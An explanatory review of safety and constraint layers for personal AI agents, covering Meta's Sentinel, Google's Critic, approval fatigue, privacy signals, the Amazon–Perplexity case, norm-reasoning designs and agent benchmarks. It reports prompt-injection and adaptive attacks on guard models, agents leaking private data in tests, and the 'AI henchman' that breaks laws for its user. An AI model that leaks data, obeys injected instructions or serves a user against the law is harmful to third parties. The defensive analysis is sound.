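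Both Meta and Google have put a separate layer between their agents and the internet. Meta's launch announcement for Muse (2026) describes Sentinel as a separate agent that runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is isolated from it at the system level. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to Axios, Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user.

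According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel monitors everything that leaves the virtual machine and checks whether an existing policy authorises the action. If none does, it prompts the user to approve the action. Muse can't override Sentinel. Sentinel's checks are therefore only as precise as the existing policies, which may be as broad as Robb's "Allow Always".

Users can choose which apps Muse connects to and, for example, whether it may only read their email or also send messages. They can change or withdraw this access at any time and tell Muse to forget something it has learned. Meta's announcement describes no way to set a rule about a message's contents, such as "don't share my address until I confirm".

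The announcement also doesn't specify whether Sentinel judges actions with a language model, ordinary code or both, so outsiders can't tell which kind of mistake it is likely to make. Users have to trust Meta with the machine too. Meta said in September that later in 2026 it would introduce a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it".

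Google's User Alignment Critic has a narrower function. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it as a second model, built with Gemini, that checks each action after the main model has planned it. The Critic vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. The main model then gets feedback and can make a new plan, or hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

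To protect the Critic from prompt injection, Google gives it only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content. A malicious page can therefore mislead the main model but can't inject instructions directly into the Critic. Google Cloud describes the Critic in Chrome's "auto browse" feature the same way. However, this restriction means the Critic has less information about the situation. For example, sending a buyer the user's address plausibly serves the goal "sell my keyboard", but without access to the conversation, the Critic would struggle to determine whether it was too early to send it.

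Chrome also uses a gating function, likewise shielded from web content, to decide which sites are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, though the first version tracked only the second list. Ordinary code lets the model write only known public web addresses, because the model could otherwise hide private data in an address.

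Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Parker writes more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause" before payments and messages. Users can follow a log of the agent's steps and can take over or stop the task, but the only standard they give the Critic is the task. The post doesn't mention standing rules that users could write for the Critic.

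Google tests these defences with automated attacks and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach them, but Parker gives no success rates. Neither company's document shows how often its layer stops harmful actions or interferes with good ones.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

Both layers rely on the user for the cases they can't decide. This works for occasional questions, but people pay less attention as prompts become more frequent. The problem is much older than AI agents. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, examined how Android users responded when the system listed an app's permissions before installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Many users who read the list would therefore still have been unable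 to make an informed choice.

People who use agents approve most requests too. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But people learn from a long run of harmless requests that they can approve without reading, and a harmful request looks much like the others.

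Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, and a user reads only every fifth prompt but always spots a harmful request when they read it. In 1,000 prompts, they would on average stop one harmful action and approve four. Making the user confirm each action twice would add work but might not make them more attentive.

*The Fog of Warnings* (2019) by Anthony Vance and colleagues, cited by Michael and Roesner, examines how unimportant notifications blur together with security warnings. An agent that asks about every calendar entry may therefore make its user less careful when it asks about a home address.

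Some users turn off approval prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but interrupting an agent doesn't help once a buyer has read an address the agent shared.

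Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often reduced the number of prompts by replacing the user's approval with an AI reviewer that the user could barely control. Precise rules would be a better substitute. For example, an agent that must withhold the address until the seller confirms a buyer needs to ask only one question per sale.

### Do a user's rules bind anyone else?

Even a perfect user-side layer controls only what the user's agent does. A user may also want the other side to follow a rule, such as a shop not selling their address to advertisers. Browser makers and privacy advocates have tried for over twenty years to communicate such wishes automatically.

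The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, became an official web standard in 2002. A website published its privacy policy in a form that software could read, stating what data it collected, why, and who would receive it. The browser then compared the policy with the user's preferences. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used a shortened version of the policy, written in codes, to decide which cookies (small files that can be used to track people) to accept.

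The browser couldn't check whether the codes were true, and it could block cookies from a site whose codes were unsatisfactory. Lorrie Cranor, who had led the work on P3P, and her colleagues examined the codes of 33,139 websites in 2010 and found errors in 11,176 of them, about a third. Some sites sent meaningless codes and still got their cookies accepted. Few other browsers adopted P3P, and Microsoft eventually dropped it. An agent that asks a shop's agent how long the shop will keep an address would face the same difficulty, because it can compare the answer with its user's wishes but can't verify it.

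Do Not Track took the opposite approach. The browser added a line, "DNT: 1", to each page request to tell the site that the user did not want to be tracked, and the site no longer had to describe itself. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011, and other browsers followed.

The Do Not Track signal was easy to send, but no law required sites to obey it, and companies and privacy advocates couldn't agree on what counted as tracking. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn the signal on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. Advertisers objected that it would no longer express a user's choice, and an industry group told its members they could ignore it. A 2013 California law made sites disclose how they responded to the signal but left them free to ignore it. The standards group closed in 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because sites could use the signal to help identify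 a browser, and Firefox removed it in 2025.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with each request to ask the site not to sell or share the user's personal data. The important change was that California's Consumer Privacy Act had just given people a right to opt out of the sale of their data, and the state's regulations required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states also require businesses to honour such signals.

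People can benefit from this only if their browser sends the signal, and Chrome, Safari and Edge had no built-in setting for it when California passed its Opt Me Out Act in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 8 October 2025, having vetoed an earlier bill that also covered mobile operating systems. From 1 January 2027, the Act will require browser makers to offer a setting that is easy to find and use. It also protects them from liability if a website ignores the signal.

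Legal backing therefore made a big difference, but only for one simple choice. The signal doesn't stop a shop from collecting an address or using it for its own purposes, and the Consumer Privacy Act covers only certain businesses, so it doesn't apply to a private buyer on Marketplace. Users also have no signal with similar legal force for "delete my address after the pickup".

Turning on Global Privacy Control in a laptop's browser changes only that browser. Muse uses a separate browser in Meta's cloud, which won't send the signal unless Meta sets it to. The Act was written with human-operated browsers in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers a browser that only an agent operates.

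### Can a platform turn a user's agent away?

A service can also refuse to deal with the agent at all. The leading case is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release in 2025, and again after the launch, that the company's AI products were not allowed to access its store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

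Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

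The main question in the appeal was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant shops. Perplexity argued that the user does. Comet runs on the user's machine, and Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from it and send back instructions without contacting Amazon. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant, unlike Safari, acts autonomously, and that Perplexity's servers direct it. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

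The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The court added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. It therefore lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court.

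The two companies also disagreed about what Amazon was protecting. Perplexity argued that Amazon was mainly worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements, FindLaw reports. Amazon denied this and said the assistant might degrade the shopping experience, for example by failing to choose the best price or delivery method. Amazon also cited security risks. Smith found the evidence for both harms weak. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

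Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling concerns only what "access" means under the two hacking laws, and doesn't give users a right to bring an agent into any shop they like. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before, showing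 shoppers a message that an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions they agreed to.

Amazon says apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta says Muse never sees passwords, but that doesn't address the complaint about identification.

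Amazon has a point that agents should be open about what they are, because a service that can't tell them from people can't apply special safeguards to them or trace a fault to one. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to exclude, including by companies that sell competing agents, as Amazon does. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would protect users' choices only if it also limited the reasons a platform could have for turning agents away.

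Where the agent runs may matter in court as well. Smith's opinion relies on Comet running on the user's machine and Perplexity's servers never communicating directly with Amazon's. Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, and the court left open whether a company with a different kind of control over its agent might itself be the one accessing the store. A later court could therefore treat Muse differently from Comet, which would give people a legal reason to prefer an agent that runs on their own device.

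## What happens when people's values conflict?

An agent that can enter every shop and follows its user's rules exactly will still meet people who want something else. The user may also want two things that don't go together. It helps to separate three conflicts, because a remedy for one may not work for the others:

- **Within one user.** A seller wants to sell a keyboard tonight, but also wants to keep strangers away from the building.
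- **Between users whose agents meet.** The seller has told their agent to give no address until the buyer commits to a price. The buyer has told theirs to commit to nothing until it knows how far away the pickup is.
- **Between the user and people who never chose the agent.** The seller is happy to have buyers at the door, but the seller's flatmate isn't.

Autili and colleagues describe people in the flatmate's position as having a "passive role". They live with a system's decisions but don't direct it, like someone whose bank uses software to decide on loans. The seller can resolve the conflict between their own values if the agent asks, and the two users can bargain through their agents, but the flatmate has no setting to change and no agent to bargain with.

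### Negotiating while the system runs

Designers usually settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the values or choosing one ethical theory. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (February 2026), Marco Autili and three co-authors argue that this can't work for long, because people disagree about the ranking and change their minds as circumstances change. They want systems to negotiate soft ethics at runtime, within limits set by hard ethics.

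One example is a drone that monitors the environment and can change its route, its sensors and how often it collects data. Aviation safety rules and airspace regulations are not negotiable. Within those rules, more frequent flights give better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on people living nearby. Some conflicts appear only later, for example when the breeding season starts or a village holds a festival under the flight path.

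Suppose a conservation agency wants hourly drone flights over a marsh, and residents want no camera above their gardens. The system might settle on hourly flights in winter and two a day in spring, with the camera off near the houses. Designers would write what the paper calls "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how the drone collects preferences, detects conflicts and stays within the law, and would leave the compromise itself to the system. The drone would also record which preferences and limits led to each decision, so that a regulator could check it.

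Software can already negotiate, but mostly about prices, where both sides can express what they want as an amount of money. There is no agreed unit for comparing a resident's privacy with a heron's undisturbed nest. The paper therefore calls for negotiation that keeps such values separate instead of combining them into a single score. It also points out that the procedure raises its own ethical questions, such as who takes part, who speaks for those who can't, and how much each side has to disclose.

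These problems would be at least as hard for personal agents. A user who exaggerates how much they care about something may get a better deal than an honest one. To bargain over the pickup, the seller's agent may have to reveal that the seller is nervous about strangers, which is private. The flatmate still has no say unless somebody represents them.

The proposal is a research agenda, not a tested system, and explicitly offers no concrete solution. It outlines plans to build the mechanisms and study them in simulations, case studies and user trials.

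### Turning norms into arguments

A more worked-out design, presented in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), gives each affected party a stand-in inside the software. It is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. In the paper's example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room, where possession is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system have each supplied norms, which together support two incompatible conclusions about whether to call the police.

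The 2018 design chose between the two conclusions by ranking the values behind the norms, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Calling the police won under one method of comparing sets of values, but the two conclusions tied under another. The outcome therefore depended on the ranking and the comparison method, both of which somebody had to supply.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) drops the overall ranking because people may never agree on one. In this version, a norm can be a duty, a permission, or a definition such as "a signature on this document counts as a contract". The software chains facts and norms into arguments and works out which arguments defeat others. Facts defeat definitions and duties that contradict them. Definitions and permissions defeat duties, and two conflicting duties normally defeat each other.

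The software then looks for the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and can answer every attack from outside. If the duties in these sets are compatible, it recommends them. If they clash, there is a dilemma. The software looks for dilemmas in four steps and can stop as soon as it finds none:

1. It considers each party's norms separately and compares the conclusions.
2. It puts all the arguments together, so that they can defeat one another.
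3. It merges the norms themselves, so that one party's definition can trigger another party's rule.
4. It applies priority rules, which determine whose norms prevail in this kind of situation.

The software never counts votes, so two parties can't overrule a third just by outnumbering them. It can also explain a recommendation by tracing which argument defeated which.

### A seller, a buyer and the law

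Here is how the method would handle a simple version of the keyboard sale. The seller and the buyer have agreed on a price, but the seller has not yet confirmed a visit. The three parties have supplied four norms, which are invented for illustration:

| Whose norm? | Type | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Duty | Until I confirm a visit, withhold my address |
| Buyer | Duty | Once we agree on a price, send me the address |
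| Buyer | Definition | Agreeing on a price counts as the seller's consent to share the address |
| Law | Permission | With consent, the address may be shared |

In step 1, the seller's norms require withholding the address and the buyer's require sending it. In step 2, the two duties defeat each other, which leaves both options open. In step 3, the buyer's definition triggers the law's permission, producing a new argument that the address may be shared. A permission defeats a duty, so this one removes the seller's duty and leaves only the buyer's. The software recommends sending the address.

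This is a bad result because the buyer has decided what counts as the seller's consent. It follows from the principle that permissions defeat duties, which makes sense within one set of rules, where a permission usually marks an exception. But a legal permission often means only that the law leaves the choice to the people involved, and in those cases the seller's preference should count.

The same thing happens in one of Liao and colleagues' own examples, in which a smart speaker overhears a possible threat to society. In one variation, the manufacturer's norms establish that it does business legally in Norway, and an invented legal norm permits such a business not to protect users' privacy. Together, these norms defeat the user's privacy norm, and the speaker reports the threat.

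The seller can get a better result by adding a definition: "Until I confirm a visit, I have not consented." The two definitions of consent now defeat each other, so step 3 no longer decides the outcome. If step 4 contains the rule "Where a person's home address is at stake, their norms prevail over those of whoever is asking for it", the seller's definition defeats the buyer's, and the permission loses its basis. The seller's duty also defeats the buyer's, so the software recommends withholding the address.

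Much therefore depends on who writes the priority rules. Liao and colleagues assume that these rules are given and say that their source will vary with the field of use. Someone also has to write norms on behalf of people who are absent. This lets the software take account of the flatmate, whom a negotiation between the seller and the buyer would leave out, but the flatmate has to trust whoever wrote those norms. All parties also have to foresee the situations that matter, because the software can't consult them when those situations arise.

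The number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially from one step to the next. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest completing as many steps as time allows. They support the design with proofs and examples rather than a trial of a working system.

### The ethical knob

Jiminy includes other people's norms in its decisions, whatever the user thinks of them. A layer that follows its user's ethics lacks this safeguard, and the obvious objection is that people will choose selfish settings. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) examines this objection with a thought experiment about self-driving cars.

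Their imaginary car has a dial for accidents in which somebody is likely to die whatever the car does. At one end, it puts other people's lives before its passenger's. At the other, it puts the passenger first, and in the middle it treats everyone equally. The passenger can also choose any position in between. If x is the weight on the passenger's life, the weight on a pedestrian's is 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the action with the lower result:

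| Weight on passenger | Weight on pedestrian | Risk to passenger if the car swerves | Risk to pedestrian if it doesn't | Weighted risks | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 and 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 and 0.28 | Stays on course |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 and 0.05 | Stays on course |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 and 0.01 | Stays on course |

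In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk. Some people might well choose such a setting. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys from 2015 in which participants were comfortable with cars that minimise deaths, but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. People who use agents to bargain face the same temptation. A seller may want other agents to disclose faults and their own agent to omit them.

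One response is to set a minimum standard that no user can lower. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that a single mandatory setting for all cars would be in everyone's interest. Contissa and colleagues feared that people might then refuse to use self-driving cars, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers. A milder version lets users choose a setting within a limited range, and Contissa and colleagues leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to accept. For example, if the law capped the passenger's weight at 0.6, a car that was certain to kill a pedestrian by staying on course could do so only if swerving had more than a two-thirds chance of killing the passenger.

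The other response is to make people pay for the settings they choose. A passenger who picks a selfish setting might escape criminal punishment, because many legal systems excuse people who act to save their own lives. The passenger could still owe compensation to the victim's family, and insurers would probably charge more for selfish settings. The manufacturer would also be liable if it offered an illegal setting.

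Liability works best when the harm is large and easy to trace, as in a car crash. It works much less well when an agent wastes a stranger's evening, since few people would sue over a bus fare and some annoyance. A popular agent could also repeat such small harms thousands of times a day. A fixed minimum therefore seems more important for personal agents than for cars, with liability as a backstop for serious losses.

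Removing the dial wouldn't prevent selfish settings, either. Contissa and colleagues point out that if manufacturers chose the setting, competition would push them to favour passengers, who buy or rent the cars. Agent providers have a similar incentive to please their users at other people's expense. A dial at least lets someone be more generous than the default.

### Loyalty and the law

The law is the most obvious fixed minimum, but people disagree about whether an agent should enforce it against its own user. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its user's benefit and follows their instructions. They want agents to be loyal only within the law, refusing illegal actions even when users order them.

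There is a serious case for loyalty without that exception. People may not give a personal agent access to their messages, money and home if it could act against them. The law is also vast and often unclear, so an agent that enforces it has to rely on an interpretation that comes largely from the company that trained it. Societies don't enforce every law to the letter either. Liao and colleagues ask who would want to buy a "totalitarian 'surveillance' device" that reported every violation its user committed. On this view, software should do what its user asks and leave courts and police to deal with lawbreakers after a fair hearing.

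O'Keefe and colleagues answer that human agents have never owed perfect loyalty. Under American agency law, which governs people who act for others, agents have to obey only lawful instructions and can't escape liability by blaming the person who gave the order. These rules assume that agents can refuse orders and that courts can punish them. Software doesn't fear prison, so replacing employees with perfectly loyal software agents would remove a check on the people in charge.

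An agent without this check has been called an "AI henchman". It may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler obeys the speed limit to avoid the police, but it will break the law whenever that serves its user. Unlike a human accomplice, it wouldn't betray its user for a lighter sentence, and its user might be able to erase its memory.

The argument is strongest for governments. In one scenario from O'Keefe and colleagues, set in 2032, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and some of them would. If every agent in the chain of command follows orders regardless of the law, nobody is left to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure whether to require law-following outside high-stakes settings like this. They also don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and they consider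 central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law much more important than niche rules.

A personal agent serves one person, who may gain from breaking a law that is good for everyone else. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true of an AI that serves everyone's preferences, but not necessarily of one that serves a single user.

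For everyday agents, the two views are closer than they first appear. Suppose the seller tells the agent to describe a keyboard with six dead keys as fully working. A henchman would estimate the chance of a complaint, while a law-following agent would refuse to write the lie. It wouldn't have to call the police, as the smart home might, so the seller would keep their privacy and could still write the message themselves. Much of the fear of a disloyal agent is that it will inform on the user, and a designer can require an agent to refuse without requiring it to inform.

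It is harder to decide how certain the agent must be that an instruction is illegal before it refuses. O'Keefe and colleagues think that today's models can already read and apply laws written in ordinary language with some reliability, without anyone translating them into code. But such a model could misjudge whether a private seller has to mention one sticky key, which may depend on the country and on what the buyer asked. It seems sensible for a personal agent to refuse when an instruction is clearly and seriously illegal, and to warn the user when the law is unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

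## How are these architectures evaluated?

No single score can show both how well a layer protects people and how much it gets in their way, so researchers test several things:

| What they test | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Conformance to written rules | Share of cases in which the layer does what its rules require |
| Prevention of harm | Share of harmful tasks the agent refuses, and share of attacks that succeed |
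| Respect for privacy norms | Leakage rate, the share of tasks in which the agent discloses something it should have withheld |
| Completion within policy | Share of tasks the agent finishes without breaking any rule |
| Cost and delay | Extra time, computing costs and questions to the user |
| Understanding and acceptance | What users allow or block, what they think their settings do, and how much control they feel they have |

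### Does the layer follow its rules?

Conformance is the easiest of these to measure because the rules define the correct answers. The layer that De Sanctis and colleagues built for the rehabilitation robot followed its rules in all 750 test cases.

The researchers told that layer which conditions held, but a personal agent's layer must itself determine which rule covers an action, and can get this wrong. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often that happens. In Yan's design, users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for broad consequences such as spending money or deleting something. A language model then sorts the agent's tools by consequence, using only each tool's name, description and input format.

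Three people labelled 120 tools by hand, including many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model. It agreed with the people about a tool's main action 90% of the time, but about the full set of actions only 69% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The layer missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

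The model was also inconsistent on difficult tools. Yan had it label ten of them ten times each, and five got different action labels on different runs. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time.

### Why most alarms can be mistaken

Stopping 4% of permitted actions sounds tolerable, but violations are usually rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 break the policy. The layer catches 99% of violations and wrongly stops 2% of the rest:

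- 0.99 × 5 ≈ 5 correct alarms
- 0.02 × 995 ≈ 20 mistaken alarms

The layer raises about 25 alarms, and about 20 of them (80%) are mistaken. The first row of the table shows this case. The second row uses the error rates from Yan's simulated "never" rules. The third uses the same layer as the first but assumes that half of all actions break the policy.

| Violations in 1,000 actions | Violations caught | Other actions wrongly stopped | Alarms | Mistaken alarms |
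|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 2% | About 25 | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 4% | About 44 | 90% |
| 500 | 99% | 2% | 505 | 2% |

Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, so the second row is probably too pessimistic for everyday use. The third row shows how a benchmark can make a layer look more reliable than it would be in practice. If half the test tasks are harmful, the layer's alarms seem almost always correct, but four out of five would be false for a user whose agent rarely does anything wrong. To make even half of that user's alarms correct, the designers would have to reduce wrongful stops from 2% to about 0.5%.

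False alarms matter most when each alarm is a question to the user, who may stop reading them. A study that reports how many violations a constraint layer catches should also report how many permitted actions it stops and how common violations were in the test.

### Harmful requests and manipulated inputs

AgentHarm and AgentDojo, two benchmarks from 2024, both involve someone with bad intentions. In AgentHarm, that person is the user, who asks the agent to carry out a multi-step task such as fraud or harassment. Researchers count refusals and calculate a harm score, which reflects how much of the task an agent completes if it doesn't refuse. The superego agent built by Watson and colleagues cut this score by up to 98.3%. When reductions are this large, AgentHarm's harmful tasks can hardly distinguish one good safety layer from another. Its harmless tasks are more informative because the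 superego's refusal rates on them varied widely.

In the AgentDojo benchmark, the user is honest and the attacker is an outsider who uses prompt injection. Researchers measure how many everyday tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Information-flow checks such as those in FIDES already stop these attacks, so researchers now also compare how useful the protected agents remain. PRUDENTIA, for example, completed 72.7% of tasks without approval. The newer AgentDyn benchmark can better distinguish between protective layers, because GAAP's performance dropped more there than on AgentDojo.

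A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks can make a system look safer than it is. Michael and Roesner point out that guard models are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the approach until something works. A layer with a mathematical guarantee is less vulnerable to these attacks, as long as its assumptions hold.

Neither benchmark covers a case like the keyboard sale, where the seller and the buyer both seem to have acted in good faith.

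### How often do agents leak?

Privacy benchmarks mostly test ordinary requests. According to *AgentPrivArena* (2026), PrivacyLens, from 2024, was the first to apply contextual integrity to the steps an agent takes. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports that PrivacyLens contains 493 cases. Each case includes a privacy norm, a short story based on it, and a record of what an agent has supposedly read and done so far. The model being tested then takes the last step, such as sending a message, and a judge checks whether that step reveals anything it shouldn't.

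An unhelpful message rarely leaks anything, so PrivacyLens also has an adjusted leakage rate, which counts only responses that score at least 2 out of 3 for helpfulness. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) shows why this is necessary. It reports PrivacyLens scores for two small open models before and after a form of safety training called MOSAIC:

| Model | Leakage rate | Adjusted leakage rate | Average helpfulness (0 to 3) |
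|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 48% | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5 with MOSAIC | 26% | 37% | 1.90 |
| Phi-4 | 38% | 42% | 2.61 |
| Phi-4 with MOSAIC | 32% | 41% | 2.27 |

Both models leaked six percentage points less often after the training. Qwen2.5 also became slightly more helpful, so it had learned to be more discreet. Most of Phi-4's apparent improvement came from becoming less helpful, since its helpful responses leaked about as often as before.

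PrivacyLens gives the model the earlier steps of a task, so the model never decides which files to open. AgentDAM (2025) has agents carry out whole tasks on websites. It tests whether they follow data minimisation, the principle that an agent should use private information only when the task requires it.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. For each task, it lists facts that the agent could use and others that it had to keep from certain people. In one task, a recruiter asks the agent to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found the candidate's background check among the files and passed on sensitive details from it.

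The instructions contain no requests for protected facts, but their wording makes leaks more likely. For example, some call for a briefing that readers can understand without any other document, which encourages the agent to include everything it has found. The table shows six of the 12 agents. Each combines a model with a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
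|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The agents were almost equally good at completing the tasks, but the worst leaked nearly three times as often as the best. The framework also mattered, and Claude Opus 5's leak rate was 11 percentage points lower in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. But the framework probably doesn't explain most of the gap between the Gemini models and the leaders, because two other models, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, each leaked at about the same rate in Google's framework as in a competing one.

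These rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. This selection could also distort the ranking somewhat, since models that resemble GPT-5.6 Sol may share its weaknesses.

The repeated runs suggest that the leaks are concentrated in particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in five runs on 46% of tasks. If it had a 32.5% chance of leaking on every task in every run, that figure would have been about 86%. The agent therefore handled many tasks safely every time and failed repeatedly on others, so a designer could look for what the tasks with repeated failures have in common.

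How much agents leak depends partly on the type of information. On average, they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Agents seem to recognise information that is sensitive nearly everywhere and to overlook information that is sensitive only in some contexts. A simple layer of code can search for card numbers, so it would help most with the information agents already protect best. Protecting booking details and preferences requires something closer to the labels or norms of contextual integrity.

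Guo and colleagues didn't show the agents the lists of protected facts or add a layer to enforce them, so the rates they report are a baseline for future layers to improve on.

### Finishing the task within the policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) measures completion under policy, which credits an agent for a task only if it finishes the task and breaks none of the policies that apply. Three open-source agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% within policy. Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one applicable policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more.

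Agents have improved greatly since then, but adding rules still makes full compliance less likely, partly because each rule is another chance to fail. An agent that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea found a similar pattern in newer agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The institutes scored three unnamed models on 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task, some for doing the work correctly and others for handling data safely. Agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the test set-up. But only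 15% to 58% of runs met every criterion.

In one customer service task, a pushy customer demanded supplier information that the agent wasn't allowed to share. In Singapore's tests of three models, two met every correctness criterion in every run, but neither had a fully safe run. The third was slightly less correct but safe in every run. A company that judged the models only by completed work would have chosen one of the two that leaked supplier information.

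Agents can look safe because they achieve little. If an agent never sends an email, nobody can tell whether the email would have contained a password. Baek and colleagues marked safety criteria that couldn't be judged for this reason "not applicable" and reported how many there were. For one model, they made up 19% of the safety criteria in a set of tasks.

The institutes in Singapore and Korea built their test environments separately, using the same tasks, criteria and models. On Singapore's six tasks, one model met every criterion in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment and 35% in Korea's. Scores for two layers from different papers may therefore differ by 20 percentage points or more even if the layers work equally well. Comparing results with and without a layer in the same study is much more reliable.

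### What people do with the controls

The delay and computing fees that a layer adds are easy to measure, as in the tests of GAAP. Measuring how much of the user's time and attention it takes is harder and requires real people.

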